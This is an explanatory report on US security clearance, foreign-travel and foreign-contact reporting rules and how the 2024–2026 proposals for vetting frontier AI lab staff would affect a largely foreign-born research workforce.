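# Security clearances and foreign-travel reporting for staff at Western frontier AI companies

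## What a security clearance requires of the person who holds it

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. Officials investigate the person's background before deciding, and they keep the decision under review for as long as the person has access. In the United States, clearance holders have duties that affect their private lives, including reporting foreign holidays, close foreign friends and, at the higher levels, foreign bank accounts.

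Several people and organisations have proposed putting the staff of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) under this system or a similar one. They worry mainly that someone will steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Security officials use the term "insider threat" for the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages. The main objection is that a large share of these employees come from abroad, and such duties are hardest on people with family in other countries.

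Few employees of frontier AI companies hold a clearance today, because few need one. The companies develop their models mostly with private money and for commercial customers, and the US government has not classified most of that work. An engineer who installs a model on a classified defence network needs a clearance, but the colleague who designed the model's training run ordinarily does not, although she may know far more that a rival would want. Britain and France have their own vetting systems, but most of the debate is American and uses the American system as its template.

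### From sponsorship to appeal

An employer has to sponsor any application for a US clearance, and a private employer can do so only within the National Industrial Security Program, which governs how contractors handle classified information. The government first clears the company, which then puts forward the employees who need access for their work on a classified contract. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates applicants and supervises most cleared contractors. Its *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* puts the program's size at more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities. A lab with no classified work cannot sponsor anyone, so clearing a lab's whole research staff would first require changing either whether the work is classified or the rules of the program.

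The sponsored employee fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86. It covers homes, jobs, relatives, debts, drug use and police record, as well as foreign trips and close foreign contacts over the previous seven years. Investigators check the answers against records, interview the applicant, and may talk to former employers, neighbours and friends. Deliberately omitting a fact often hurts the applicant's chances more than the fact itself would have.

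An adjudicator then decides whether to grant access, using the test in *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (SEAD 4), in force since June 2017. The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), whose director sets clearance policy across the executive branch. Access must be "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States", and any doubt counts against the applicant. The adjudicator works through thirteen guidelines, which range from allegiance and foreign influence to debt, alcohol and misuse of computers, and weighs the findings together under what SEAD 4 calls the whole-person concept. Recency, motive and exposure to pressure all count. A single serious finding can be enough for a refusal, but an adjudicator who considers the risk manageable can recommend approval with a warning or with conditions.

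After a clearance is approved, automated checks known as continuous vetting search the holder's records for new arrests, debts and similar events. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that DCSA has dropped periodic reinvestigations for contractor staff in continuous vetting and now requires an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever the level of clearance. Holders of a Secret clearance, who used to be reinvestigated about every ten years, now have to complete paperwork more often.

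Contractor employees who face refusal can contest it under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992). The department sends a statement of reasons, and the applicant answers in writing and may request a hearing before an administrative judge. Either side can then go to an appeal board. In the case covered by the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Appeal Board Decision* (2006), the applicant received a statement of reasons in October 2004, on grounds of foreign influence and foreign preference. A judge ruled in the applicant's favour in July 2005. The government's lawyers appealed, and the board issued its decision in February 2006, sixteen months after the statement of reasons. An AI researcher waiting that long for access would miss several generations of models. SEAD 4 itself gives applicants no right to challenge a refusal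 in court.

### Foreign influence and foreign preference

Two of the thirteen guidelines matter most to a foreign-born workforce. Guideline B, on foreign influence, covers ties that could divide a person's allegiance or expose them to pressure. Contact with a parent, business partner or friend abroad can raise a concern if it creates a "heightened risk" of manipulation, pressure or coercion. So can owning substantial property or investments in another country, or living with someone who is vulnerable to such pressure. These ties can matter even if the applicant has done nothing wrong. If an applicant's mother lives in Tehran, for example, officials there could threaten her to put pressure on the applicant.

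The adjudicator weighs this against mitigating conditions. The relative's country or occupation may make a conflict unlikely, the contact may be casual and rare, or the applicant's ties to the United States may be so deep and long-standing that the adjudicator can expect them to side with it. Prompt compliance with reporting rules also counts in the applicant's favour, so cleared people have a personal interest in reporting.

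SEAD 4 forbids discrimination on grounds of national origin. It also directs adjudicators to consider the country where a foreign contact lives, including whether that country is known to target US citizens for secrets. Both instructions can hold at once on paper. In practice an applicant with parents in Shanghai has more to explain than one with parents in Toronto, and birthplace predicts fairly well where a person's parents live. A tie to a difficult country is still no automatic bar. In one Department of Defense (2017) case the department raised foreign-influence concerns over an applicant's connections to Afghanistan, and after review the applicant won eligibility. (The case concerned access to sensitive information rather than a clearance proper.)

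Guideline C, on foreign preference, covers conduct that suggests the person would put another country first, such as taking a post in a foreign government. SEAD 4 relaxed this guideline, which ClearanceJobs (2017), a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, described as the directive's only major change after eight years of review. Under the 2005 version, using the rights of a foreign citizenship could itself disqualify a US citizen. Under SEAD 4, dual citizenship is not disqualifying unless there is a real conflict with US interests or an attempt at concealment. Hiding a foreign passport is a concern, and so is failing to use a US passport when entering or leaving the United States.

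### Citizens, residents and everyone else

Executive Order 12968, the 1995 presidential order behind the clearance system, restricts clearances to US citizens, so even permanent residents are ineligible. An agency can instead grant a Limited Access Authorization to a non-citizen with special expertise if there is a compelling reason and investigators can properly check the last ten years of the person's life. The authorization is limited to a specific contract or project, and for contractors it goes no higher than the Secret level. It also covers only information that the United States would release to the person's own country. This may give a British engineer some useful access, but it gives a Chinese or Russian citizen almost none, however long they have lived in California. A clearance requirement for lab staff would therefore exclude permanent residents and visa holders before any background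 investigation began.

Unlike the clearance rules, US export law treats permanent residents, refugees and asylees the same as citizens. Anyone else is a "foreign person". Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export, and the employer may need a licence first. A Chinese-born permanent resident, whom the clearance rules exclude, can therefore work with export-controlled technology without a licence, while the employer may need one for a colleague on a work visa. Companies manage the difference through a technology control plan, which contains written procedures for who may see what and under which safeguards. Neither the clearance rules nor export law depends on birthplace as such, so a naturalised citizen can apply for a clearance and is not a foreign person.

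### What the holder must report

The duties about travel and contacts come from ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3), which took effect in June 2017. It covers everyone with access to classified information, including contractors. It also covers anyone in a "sensitive position", meaning a job in or supporting an agency where the jobholder could seriously harm national security even without seeing anything classified. The government can therefore impose clearance-style duties on people who handle no classified information, but only where their work supports an agency, which most work at AI labs does not.

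Under SEAD 3, a cleared person must submit an itinerary before any private trip abroad. It must include the dates, route, carriers, passport data, names of foreign travelling companions, an emergency contact, and any planned meetings with foreign citizens, companies or officials, with the reason for each. After the trip, the traveller must also report unplanned contacts, trouble with police or customs, and anything suspicious. The traveller has five business days after returning to report changes to the itinerary or an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico. In an emergency, the traveller can tell a supervisor orally before leaving and file the full report afterwards. Puerto Rico, Guam and other US territories do not count as foreign.

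Whether a clearance holder must report contact with a foreigner depends on the nature of the relationship, not on where it began. Chatting with a stranger on a train is exempt. A continuing association that involves affection, obligation or intimacy is reportable, and so is an exchange of personal information. ODNI applies the same test to friends on social media. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2021), which interprets the rules for contractors, counts an exchange of personal information only if the employee knows the other person's name and nationality, has disclosed something not normally open to the public, and expects further contact. Dealings with foreigners purely as part of official duties are exempt.

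SEAD 3 defines a "foreign national" as anyone who is not a US citizen or national, so permanent residents count. This hardly matters in a defence plant staffed almost wholly by citizens, but a cleared researcher's closest friends at an AI lab might include a Canadian, an Indian and two Chinese nationals. The researcher would have to report each friendship once it went beyond work, giving the friend's name, citizenship and occupation and describing the relationship. Cleared people must also report one another for signs such as unexplained wealth, heavy drinking, or unwillingness to follow security rules.

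The level of the clearance determines how much more goes into the file:

| Matter to report | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Private foreign travel and close foreign contacts | Yes | Yes |
| Applying for foreign citizenship; holding or using a foreign passport | Yes | Yes |
| Arrests; treatment for alcohol or drug problems | Yes | Yes |
| Money | Bankruptcy, debts over 120 days late | The same, plus garnished wages and any windfall of $10,000 or more |
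| Foreign property, bank accounts or business | No | Yes |
| Voting in a foreign election | No | Yes |
| Marriage, a live-in partner, a foreign roommate for over 30 days | No | Yes |

If an immigrant with a Top Secret clearance inherits a share of her grandmother's flat abroad, she would have to report the property and, if her share is worth enough, the inheritance too.

Agencies can add their own rules. The Defense Business Board, a Pentagon advisory body, requires a questionnaire at least seven days before departure and further paperwork on return. Private employees doing civilian work can also come under SEAD 3. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* applies SEAD 3 to cleared staff at companies the commission licenses. These companies are perhaps the nearest existing parallel to a cleared AI lab.

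Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry*, which summarises a DCSA report, gives figures of more than 22,000 suspicious-contact reports from cleared industry in fiscal 2025 and about 2,900 identified incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology. The suspicious-contact reports concern approaches to companies and their staff, most often by email (30%), rather than personal travel. They give counterintelligence officers material to work with, but the figures do not show how much of it comes from travel reports.

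### Whether a contractor needs permission

Under SEAD 3, a covered person must give notice of foreign travel and, apart from the exceptions, "must receive approval prior to the foreign travel". The head of the government agency or a delegate, not the employer, may refuse a trip that poses an unacceptable risk, where the safety of the traveller or of classified information "cannot be reasonably ensured". ODNI's *Frequently Asked Questions for Departments and Agencies* confirms that agencies can disapprove private travel and may list countries approved in advance. Dual citizens follow the same procedure as everyone else.

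The rules are less clear for contractors because the official texts do not quite match. In the Federal Register's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM); Amendment* (2021), the Defense Department's introduction refers to contractors' duty to "report and obtain pre-approval" of private trips, but the amended rule mentions only reporting. The amendment was meant to delay the start date for reporting to August 24, 2022, while the department changed its software, because companies had complained that they could not file thousands of trips one at a time.

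DCSA's letter of the same month covers most people. Under it, the Defense Department regards a contractor's trip as approved once the employee has notified the company's security officer and provided a full itinerary, the company has reported that itinerary to the government, and the company has given the employee a link to official travel-safety advice. If the destination appears in the intelligence community's annual threat assessment, the company must also have arranged a briefing with a DCSA counterintelligence agent. No official has to consider the trip and agree to it. Companies that use DCSA's bulk-upload tool may submit their reports at intervals of up to 30 days, so the government can apparently learn of a short trip after the traveller is home.

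So the ordinary cleared contractor must report foreign travel and be briefed, and "approval" follows from completing those steps. Some contracts, however, can require actual approval. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid* also refers contractors to their government customers for further requirements on staff with access to compartmented intelligence or special access programmes, the most closely held categories. SEAD 3 also still allows the agency to refuse a trip, whether or not anyone uses that power.

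### Four duties, and the freedom to resign

A proposal to treat AI researchers "like cleared staff" could mean any of four duties. A reporting duty requires the employee to give notice before she travels. An approval duty requires her to get permission first, which an official can refuse. A prohibition bars her from a destination whatever her reasons. SEAD 3 names no forbidden country, though an agency that refused every request for one country would produce the same result. The fourth kind of duty continues after she leaves the job. Holders of US clearances sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life, but the SEAD 3 travel rules apply only while a person has access or holds a sensitive position, so a former holder can fly to Beijing without telling anyone. A rule that restricted AI researchers' travel for some years after they left a lab would go further than SEAD 3.

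Someone who ignores SEAD 3, or travels after being refused permission, faces administrative action, which can include losing the clearance. In a job that requires clearance, this usually means losing the job, a severe penalty for someone with a mortgage and a specialised career. But the person can always avoid the penalty by giving up the access first. Resigning does not lift an exit ban in a state that takes people's passports or stops them at the border. The American clearance system is therefore better compared with other conditions of employment than with the exit bans that authoritarian states impose on scientists.

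Resignation is a weaker safeguard for people on work visas. A worker on an H-1B, the common visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. This hardly matters under the present system, because people on work visas cannot hold clearances, but it would matter if a lab or the government required all research staff to get travel approval.

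### A family visit to Shanghai

Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company grew up in Shanghai, came to the United States for a doctorate and later became a citizen. Her parents still live in Shanghai, and she wants to spend ten days with them at the Lunar New Year. China does not recognise dual nationality, so she will travel on her American passport with a Chinese visa.

If no reporting rule applies to her, as is the case for most lab staff, she can get a visa and travel without reporting the trip to the government. Export law still applies to what she carries. If her laptop held controlled technical files, taking them to China would be an export regardless of her citizenship.

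A company decides what its own travel policy adds to the clearance rules. It might require an employee to tell the security team about a trip, leave her work laptop at home, take a blank loan device and report any odd approaches when she returns. The company can discipline or dismiss her for ignoring the policy. The government has no part in it, and a competitor may not have one.

Now suppose that she holds a clearance through a defence contract. Before the trip she notifies the company's security officer. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Job Aid* (2022) gives the officer a checklist of details to collect from her. She provides her name, destination, dates, flights and passport details, and lists the people she plans to see (her parents, an aunt and two school friends) and why. She also reads the travel advice. Because China is in the intelligence community's threat assessment, the company arranges a counterintelligence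 briefing too. The Defense Department then regards her trip as approved. If one of the school friends brings along a cousin who works at a Chinese AI company and is curious about her job, she reports that when she returns. If she adds a weekend in Tokyo, she reports the change within five business days. If her father has a stroke in October, she can call her supervisor, leave that night and do the paperwork later.

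A clearance holder with parents abroad had to list them on her questionnaire, so adjudicators have already considered them under Guideline B. A properly reported visit to them is unlikely to change that assessment much. She could lose her clearance over an unreported visit, because failing to disclose a foreign association when the rules require it is itself a ground for concern.

A rule that actually requires approval before travel changes her position more than any of this. She submits the same details, then waits for an answer that may come after holiday fares to Shanghai have doubled. The official reviewing her request sees someone with valuable knowledge and two elderly relatives within a rival state's reach, and gets no credit if the visit goes well. If the request is refused, she can stay home, go and lose her access, or resign and go, a choice that a colleague with parents in Ohio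 would never have to make.

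## What has been proposed for frontier AI staff

People who want frontier AI staff vetted have written a lot about the vetting but very little about what staff could and couldn't do afterwards. Most of their proposals don't make clear, for example, whether a researcher with parents in Shanghai could still visit them. The most demanding plans date from 2024 and came from individuals and research groups. In 2026 the President and several members of Congress put forward much milder measures: voluntary help for companies, voluntary guidance, and a duty on large defence suppliers to report how they vet their staff. None of these measures would require an AI researcher to hold a clearance.

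### The plans of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a German-born former OpenAI researcher, made the most far-reaching proposal. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, he argued that AI might match human AI researchers within a few years, and that the labs guarded their methods so poorly that China could take them. He wanted research staff to undergo strict vetting, hold security clearances and work in the sealed rooms that governments use for classified material. Security officers would monitor them constantly and test their integrity from time to time, and they would have much less freedom to leave. Aschenbrenner did not say whether he meant leaving the building, the job or the country, which matters because the present clearance system always lets people resign.

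He expected a government-led project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. If the work became classified, existing clearance rules would cover the researchers' travel, foreign contacts and family ties without any new law. Most researchers without US citizenship would then be unable to continue their work at the site.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, catalogued 38 ways to steal a model's weights and described five security levels, each meant to hold off a stronger attacker. Some of the methods, such as bribery and extortion, target employees rather than computers, so the RAND team advised companies to run insider-threat programmes. They also advised keeping the weights on a few closely watched systems and reducing the number of people with access. The highest level would have to withstand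 the most capable states, and the team thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, named after that level, has since worked on a standard for it, including personnel security.

Gladstone AI, a small company that advises the US government, wrote its action plan, *Defense in Depth* (2024), under a State Department contract. The plan proposed a new federal agency to license the training of the most powerful models. Such an agency could make staff vetting a condition of the licence, even for labs that had never sold anything to the Pentagon. None of the measures that US officials or legislators proposed in 2026 for vetting lab staff would cover those labs.

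### What the companies wanted clearances for

The labs have asked for clearances themselves, though for a different purpose. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the White House, which was then preparing its AI Action Plan, to speed up clearances for people in the industry so they could work more closely with the intelligence agencies. If a lab's security team includes cleared people, an agency can share classified details with them about which foreign group is trying to break in and how. A handful of cleared staff might be enough for this, and the company could choose citizens for those jobs.

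Anthropic was asking for access to the government's secrets, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the government to protect the labs' secrets. Both plans involve clearances, but Anthropic's would not change most researchers' lives. The White House took up the general idea of cooperation in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which told agencies to work with leading developers against security risks, including insider threats.

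### Four words in a presidential memorandum

A more specific instruction followed on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of the memorandum covers how the military and the intelligence agencies buy and use AI. In Section 4(c), on protecting the technology, the President gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships may include shared threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, better protection for data centres, and "assisting with personnel vetting".

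Those last four words are the memorandum's only reference to vetting lab staff. Under them, an agency might check a company's new hires against its own files, train the company's screeners, or sponsor clearances for a few people on the company's security team. These options would affect a foreign-born workforce very differently, because a name check can cover people of any nationality, while only citizens can get a clearance.

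The memorandum sets no citizenship test for lab staff and does not mention their travel or foreign contacts. It does not penalize a company that declines the help. Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in section 2, but staff vetting is not among those policies. "Willing" describes the company, not its employees, so if a lab accepted the offer and made a government check a condition of employment, a researcher who objected would have to argue with her employer or find another job.

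Other parts of the memorandum could affect some of the same people. The White House promised a classified annex within 90 days, which might contain more about personnel. It also asked for plans to set up secure government computing facilities and a reserve of AI specialists from outside government whom agencies could call on. Specialists who did classified work through either scheme would need clearances, but their colleagues at the lab would not.

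The 120 days ended on October 3. Four days later Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, about insider threats at AI companies. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he asked for a staff briefing on topics including which Pentagon offices were responsible for countering such threats. Because Banks had a bill on the subject and still had to ask, the partnerships had probably not become very visible.

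### S. 5601, a bill about suppliers

Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29, a week before Banks's letter. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill would apply to a company that has, or is seeking, Defense Department contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or for services that use them. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, counting its affiliates, or use a model from a company that did. A software firm that builds on another company's model could therefore be covered without training a model itself.

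The bill would most obviously apply to the leading American labs. According to The Vanguard USA, four of them won Pentagon contracts in 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million, and eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, reached agreements with the department in May 2026. But a contract may pay far less than its ceiling, so whether a lab is covered could depend on whether the regulations count the ceiling or the money spent. Anthropic is in dispute with the department over military use of its models, and the department left it out of the May agreements. A lab that neither holds nor seeks defence contracts of that size would have no duties under the bill, however valuable its weights. The same goes for a European developer such as Mistral in France. Google DeepMind's British research spending would presumably count towards Google's total, because the bill includes affiliates.

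If the bill passed, the Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to issue regulations. Covered companies would then have to report their policies and security measures, including those on personnel vetting, access controls, insider threats and the theft of model weights. They would submit this information with any bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would also have to report any material incident in which they knew or suspected that someone had stolen, sabotaged or gained unauthorised access to a model. They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk, and the Secretary would then have seven days to inform the House and Senate Armed Services committees.

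According to The Vanguard USA, the bill would set reporting requirements for companies but would not prescribe how they vet staff. A company could apparently comply by truthfully reporting that it runs an ordinary commercial background check and has no rule on private travel. The Pentagon might then prefer a supplier with stricter policies, and the committees might ask difficult questions, but no official would investigate individual employees. The reported terms do not include a citizenship test for employees or require them to report trips or foreign friends. The bill would also direct the department to publish voluntary guidance on reducing insider risk.

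The bill's known provisions do not require travel reporting, but companies might still tighten their own rules. A security chief who has to certify the company's policies every three months will want them to be credible. In practice, the 72-hour notice also covers "suspected" trouble, since a company can hardly wait for a conviction before deciding whether a risk is acute. Suppose an engineer with access to the weights stops answering messages during a holiday in China. If her company has a travel-reporting rule, it knows where she is and when she should have returned. Otherwise, it may have to start by asking her friends. The bill could therefore lead labs to adopt travel-reporting rules that no legislator had debated.

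### The year-end defence bill

The Senate sent S. 5601 to its Armed Services Committee, and the bill would still have to pass both chambers. Provisions like these often become law as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes almost every year. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* says Banks worked on NDAA language that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats.

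The public record of the bill is less clear. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had passed only the committee stage. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's published summary of its version, the section on cybersecurity and AI covers autonomous weapons, security standards for AI agents and data centres on military bases. It lists nothing on vetting the staff of AI companies. A summary can leave out smaller provisions, but this one gives no evidence that the committee had adopted anything as substantial as S. 5601.

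Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered a closely related text in the House in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) would have the Secretary of Defense issue expressly voluntary guidance for AI contractors on insider threats and espionage. The amendment would cover contractors that develop, maintain or operate AI for the department and have access to models or related technical information, regardless of contract size. The guidance would have to identify the roles and systems that need extra protection, recommend measures according to how sensitive a person's access is, and address personnel vetting. The amendment contains nothing on citizenship, travel or foreign contacts.

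Jackson also asked for a report to Congress by July 1, 2028, recommending any additional legal powers the Secretary thought necessary. This could lead to a voluntary scheme becoming compulsory after the Pentagon had studied the risk. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach a vote, so offering an amendment does not put it in the bill.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* also includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents, which is easy to confuse with the reporting scheme described above. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* explains that an "incident" means an AI system causing unintended harm, performing much worse than it should or operating outside its approved limits, so an engineer suspected of spying would not count. A separate bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young,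 the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, is closer to the subject. According to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*, it would have the NSA write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from dangers that include insider threats.

In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final NDAA, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain and politically complicated after Democrats won both chambers. Legislators were still trying to add to it on December 1. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a push from both parties for stricter controls on chip exports. The push gained force after The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials regarded a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive as a Chinese intelligence asset. The additions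 that the roundup lists are about where chips go, and none would extend SEAD 3's rule on foreign contacts to the AI industry.

If S. 5601 does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Gillibrand would then be in the majority and Banks in the minority.

### Foreign staff as the stated worry

Some supporters of the official texts have raised nationality, though the texts themselves avoid it. In the Fox interview, Banks brought up Chinese nationals working in American AI labs. His letter to Hegseth cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage to benefit businesses in China. A Pentagon official writing regulations under S. 5601 would know what its sponsor had in mind, as would a company deciding which employees to look at first.

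Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI, has gone further in singling out foreign staff but has proposed less. Its chair, Amy Kremer, told Fox News Digital that the AI industry was a national security threat. Mint reported her remarks after an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, was arrested for allegedly hiding a recorder in a conference room. The group was concerned that foreign nationals at AI companies, under weak federal oversight, could expose sensitive information. Kremer said that information about a company's projects, partners and competitors could be useful even to someone who had not stolen a whole model.

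This is a fair observation about espionage, and it applies even to staff who work far from the weights, such as those who book meeting rooms. But in her reported remarks, Kremer did not propose a way to act on it, such as clearances or travel rules, or say which foreign nationals she meant. The term covers a British citizen on a work visa, a Chinese-born person who has been a permanent resident for twenty years, and the Saudi engineer, who is also a permanent resident.

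The table compares the proposals that would bear most directly on staff:

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who checks staff | Does citizenship matter? | Private travel and foreign contacts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Research staff at frontier labs | The government | Yes, under present clearance rules | Less freedom to leave; no travel procedure | Prison for leaking secrets |
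| NSPM-11, from the White House | Companies that volunteer | The company, with government help | No test stated | Not mentioned | None for declining |
| S. 5601, as described by The Vanguard USA | Large AI suppliers to the Pentagon | The company, which reports its methods | No test among the reported terms | Not among the reported terms | None reported for individual staff |
| Jackson amendment | AI contractors of any size with access to models or technical data | The company, if it follows the guidance | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
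| Humans First, as reported by Mint | Foreign nationals at AI companies | Not specified | Yes | No measure named | None named |

Of the five proposals, only Aschenbrenner's would plainly subject researchers to SEAD 3, and it would do so through clearances rather than a separate travel rule. None of the five would bar trips to rival states, the restriction that worries many foreign-born researchers most. The federal action in 2026 that did depend on nationality was an export letter in June, after which some foreign staff lost access.

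### The argument for clearing lab staff

Aschenbrenner's argument for clearances begins with the labs' knowledge of how to train models. Stolen weights give a rival one model, which will be out of date within a year or so, but a rival can apply stolen training methods to its own next model and the one after that. He thought the most important methods could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger. A company can restrict the weights to a few machines and set an alarm for large transfers, but it has much more trouble protecting an idea that someone can write on a sheet of paper or remember from a meeting. If technical controls cannot contain this kind of knowledge, the company has to rely on the people who have it. Kremer's point about partners and projects is a weaker version of the same argument.

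Aschenbrenner put the number of people with access to the most important secrets in the thousands. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 employees know a secret and each has a one in 2,000 chance of passing it to a foreign service in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is about 63%. Vetting that halved each person's risk would reduce this to about 39%. Letting only 200 people know the secret would reduce it to about 10%, even without vetting, which supports RAND's advice to reduce access. But a lab may work faster if its researchers share ideas freely, which would give it a reason to prefer vetting to restricting access.

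The argument is strongest for checks that only a government can make. A commercial screening firm can look up court records, debts and previous jobs, but it cannot search intelligence files, ask an allied service about a former employer, or recognise that a consultant who keeps inviting an engineer to conferences is an officer of a foreign ministry. Lying on a clearance questionnaire is a federal crime, whereas an applicant caught lying on a job application usually loses only the job. In his letter Banks accepted that leading companies already run security programmes, but argued that private industry could not alone deal with a threat of this size. IANS noted that he identified no new espionage incident at the companies in the Pentagon's May agreements, so his argument rests on the value of the target and on older cases.

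Competition for staff is another reason for the government to make these duties mandatory, though the 2026 texts do not address it. A lab that demanded travel reports and interviews with former flatmates would lose some candidates to a rival that did not. If the government imposed the same duties on every lab, no American company would have this disadvantage against another, though all of them might lose people to companies in London or Paris. Under a voluntary scheme, the first company to take part would still be at a disadvantage in recruitment.

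The case for clearances in particular is less obvious, because an agency could check a lab's staff, including non-citizens, against intelligence files without deciding on anyone's access to classified information. NSPM-11 is already broad enough for agencies to offer such checks. Travel reporting has a different rationale. A briefed traveller may recognise an approach, and an officer who reads many reports may notice the same "recruiter" in several of them. The case for requiring permission to travel also assumes that a person is much easier to threaten or detain on a rival's territory than to reach by telephone in California. This is plausible for some trips to some countries, but a permission rule would not stop a willing spy from sending files from home.

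Government checks also work least well on the people who worry Banks most. American records can show a good deal about an engineer who grew up in Ohio, but little about the first twenty-five years of one who grew up in Shanghai, where American investigators cannot go to interview the neighbours. A clean result for such a person may mean only that investigators found no records, and an adjudicator could refuse a clearance for that reason alone.

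## Who would be affected, and what happened when foreign staff lost access in June 2026

No frontier AI company publishes how many of its researchers come from abroad or lack American citizenship, so estimates of whom a clearance rule would affect have to start from counts of the wider field. These counts measure birthplace, education or citizenship, which news reports often confuse.

A researcher born in Wuhan who took all her degrees in Michigan and then became a US citizen is foreign-born but US-educated. A US-born researcher with a first degree from Oxford is foreign-educated. A Canadian who studied at Stanford and works on a visa is foreign-born and a non-citizen. Of the three, only the Canadian couldn't apply for a US clearance.

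### Birthplace, education and citizenship

Education is the easiest to count because researchers list their degrees online. The Global AI Talent Tracker, from the Paulson Institute's research group MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and uses the country of their first degree as a stand-in for where they came from. In the second edition, on the 2022 conference, 38% of the researchers at US institutions had a first degree from China and 37% had one from the United States, so about 63% had a foreign first degree. In the first edition, on the 2019 conference, the Chinese share was 27% and the American share 31%, so the foreign share was 69%.

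*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a Just Security article on how AI labs can comply with export law, gives different figures. It puts the Chinese-educated share of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences at 38%, up from 29% five years earlier. The 38% appears to be MacroPolo's 2022 figure for US institutions, while the 29% matches its 2019 figure worldwide. In a like-for-like comparison, the share rose from 27% to 38% at US institutions and from 29% to 47% worldwide.

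The same article reports that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at US institutions, but MacroPolo's 2022 data imply about a third. In MacroPolo's sample, 47% of researchers had Chinese first degrees. Of the whole sample, 42% worked in the United States, and 38% of those had Chinese first degrees, so 16% of the sample had Chinese first degrees and worked there. The 72% may describe a narrower group, such as people who went on to an American doctorate.

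Just Security reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The article doesn't explain whom CSET counted as "leading". The foreign-born share alone cannot be higher than 70%, and it is probably lower, because the figure also includes Americans who studied abroad. The combined figure is believable, since MacroPolo got 63% for education alone. The National Science Foundation's surveys show a similar pattern in a broader group, with more than half of US workers with doctorates in computing and mathematics born abroad.

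Citizenship matters most for clearances, but the data on it are the worst. The nearest proxy is the National Science Foundation's count of new doctorates. Students on temporary visas earn roughly three-fifths of those in computer science. They are non-citizens at graduation, but many later become permanent residents and then citizens. How long this takes depends heavily on birthplace, because US law caps the share of employment-based green cards that people born in any one country can receive. An engineer born in India may wait more than a decade for permanent residence, then usually another five years to naturalise. A lab that hires mostly young researchers will therefore have more non-citizens than a survey of senior scientists would suggest.

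The companies have provided little evidence. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) described many of Anthropic's employees as foreign nationals but gave no number. When Meta set up its superintelligence lab in the summer of 2025, The New York Times reported that all eleven researchers named in an internal memo were immigrants, and that seven of them were born in China. These recruits were too few and too prominent to represent a whole company, and the memo didn't cover citizenship.

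### How many Chinese researchers stay

Most Chinese researchers who start a career in the United States stay there. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, followed up on 100 leading Chinese researchers whom MacroPolo had found at US universities and companies in 2019, and 87 were still doing research at US institutions. CSET's *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) covers a much larger group, foreign students who earned science and engineering doctorates at US universities between 2000 and 2015. About 77% of them still lived in the country in early 2017, as did about 90% of the Chinese graduates.

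Both sides of the argument over clearances can use these numbers. They show how many people a badly designed rule could drive away. They also suggest that people with jobs, houses and children in California don't leave easily, since most of the Carnegie group stayed through six years of worsening relations between the two countries.

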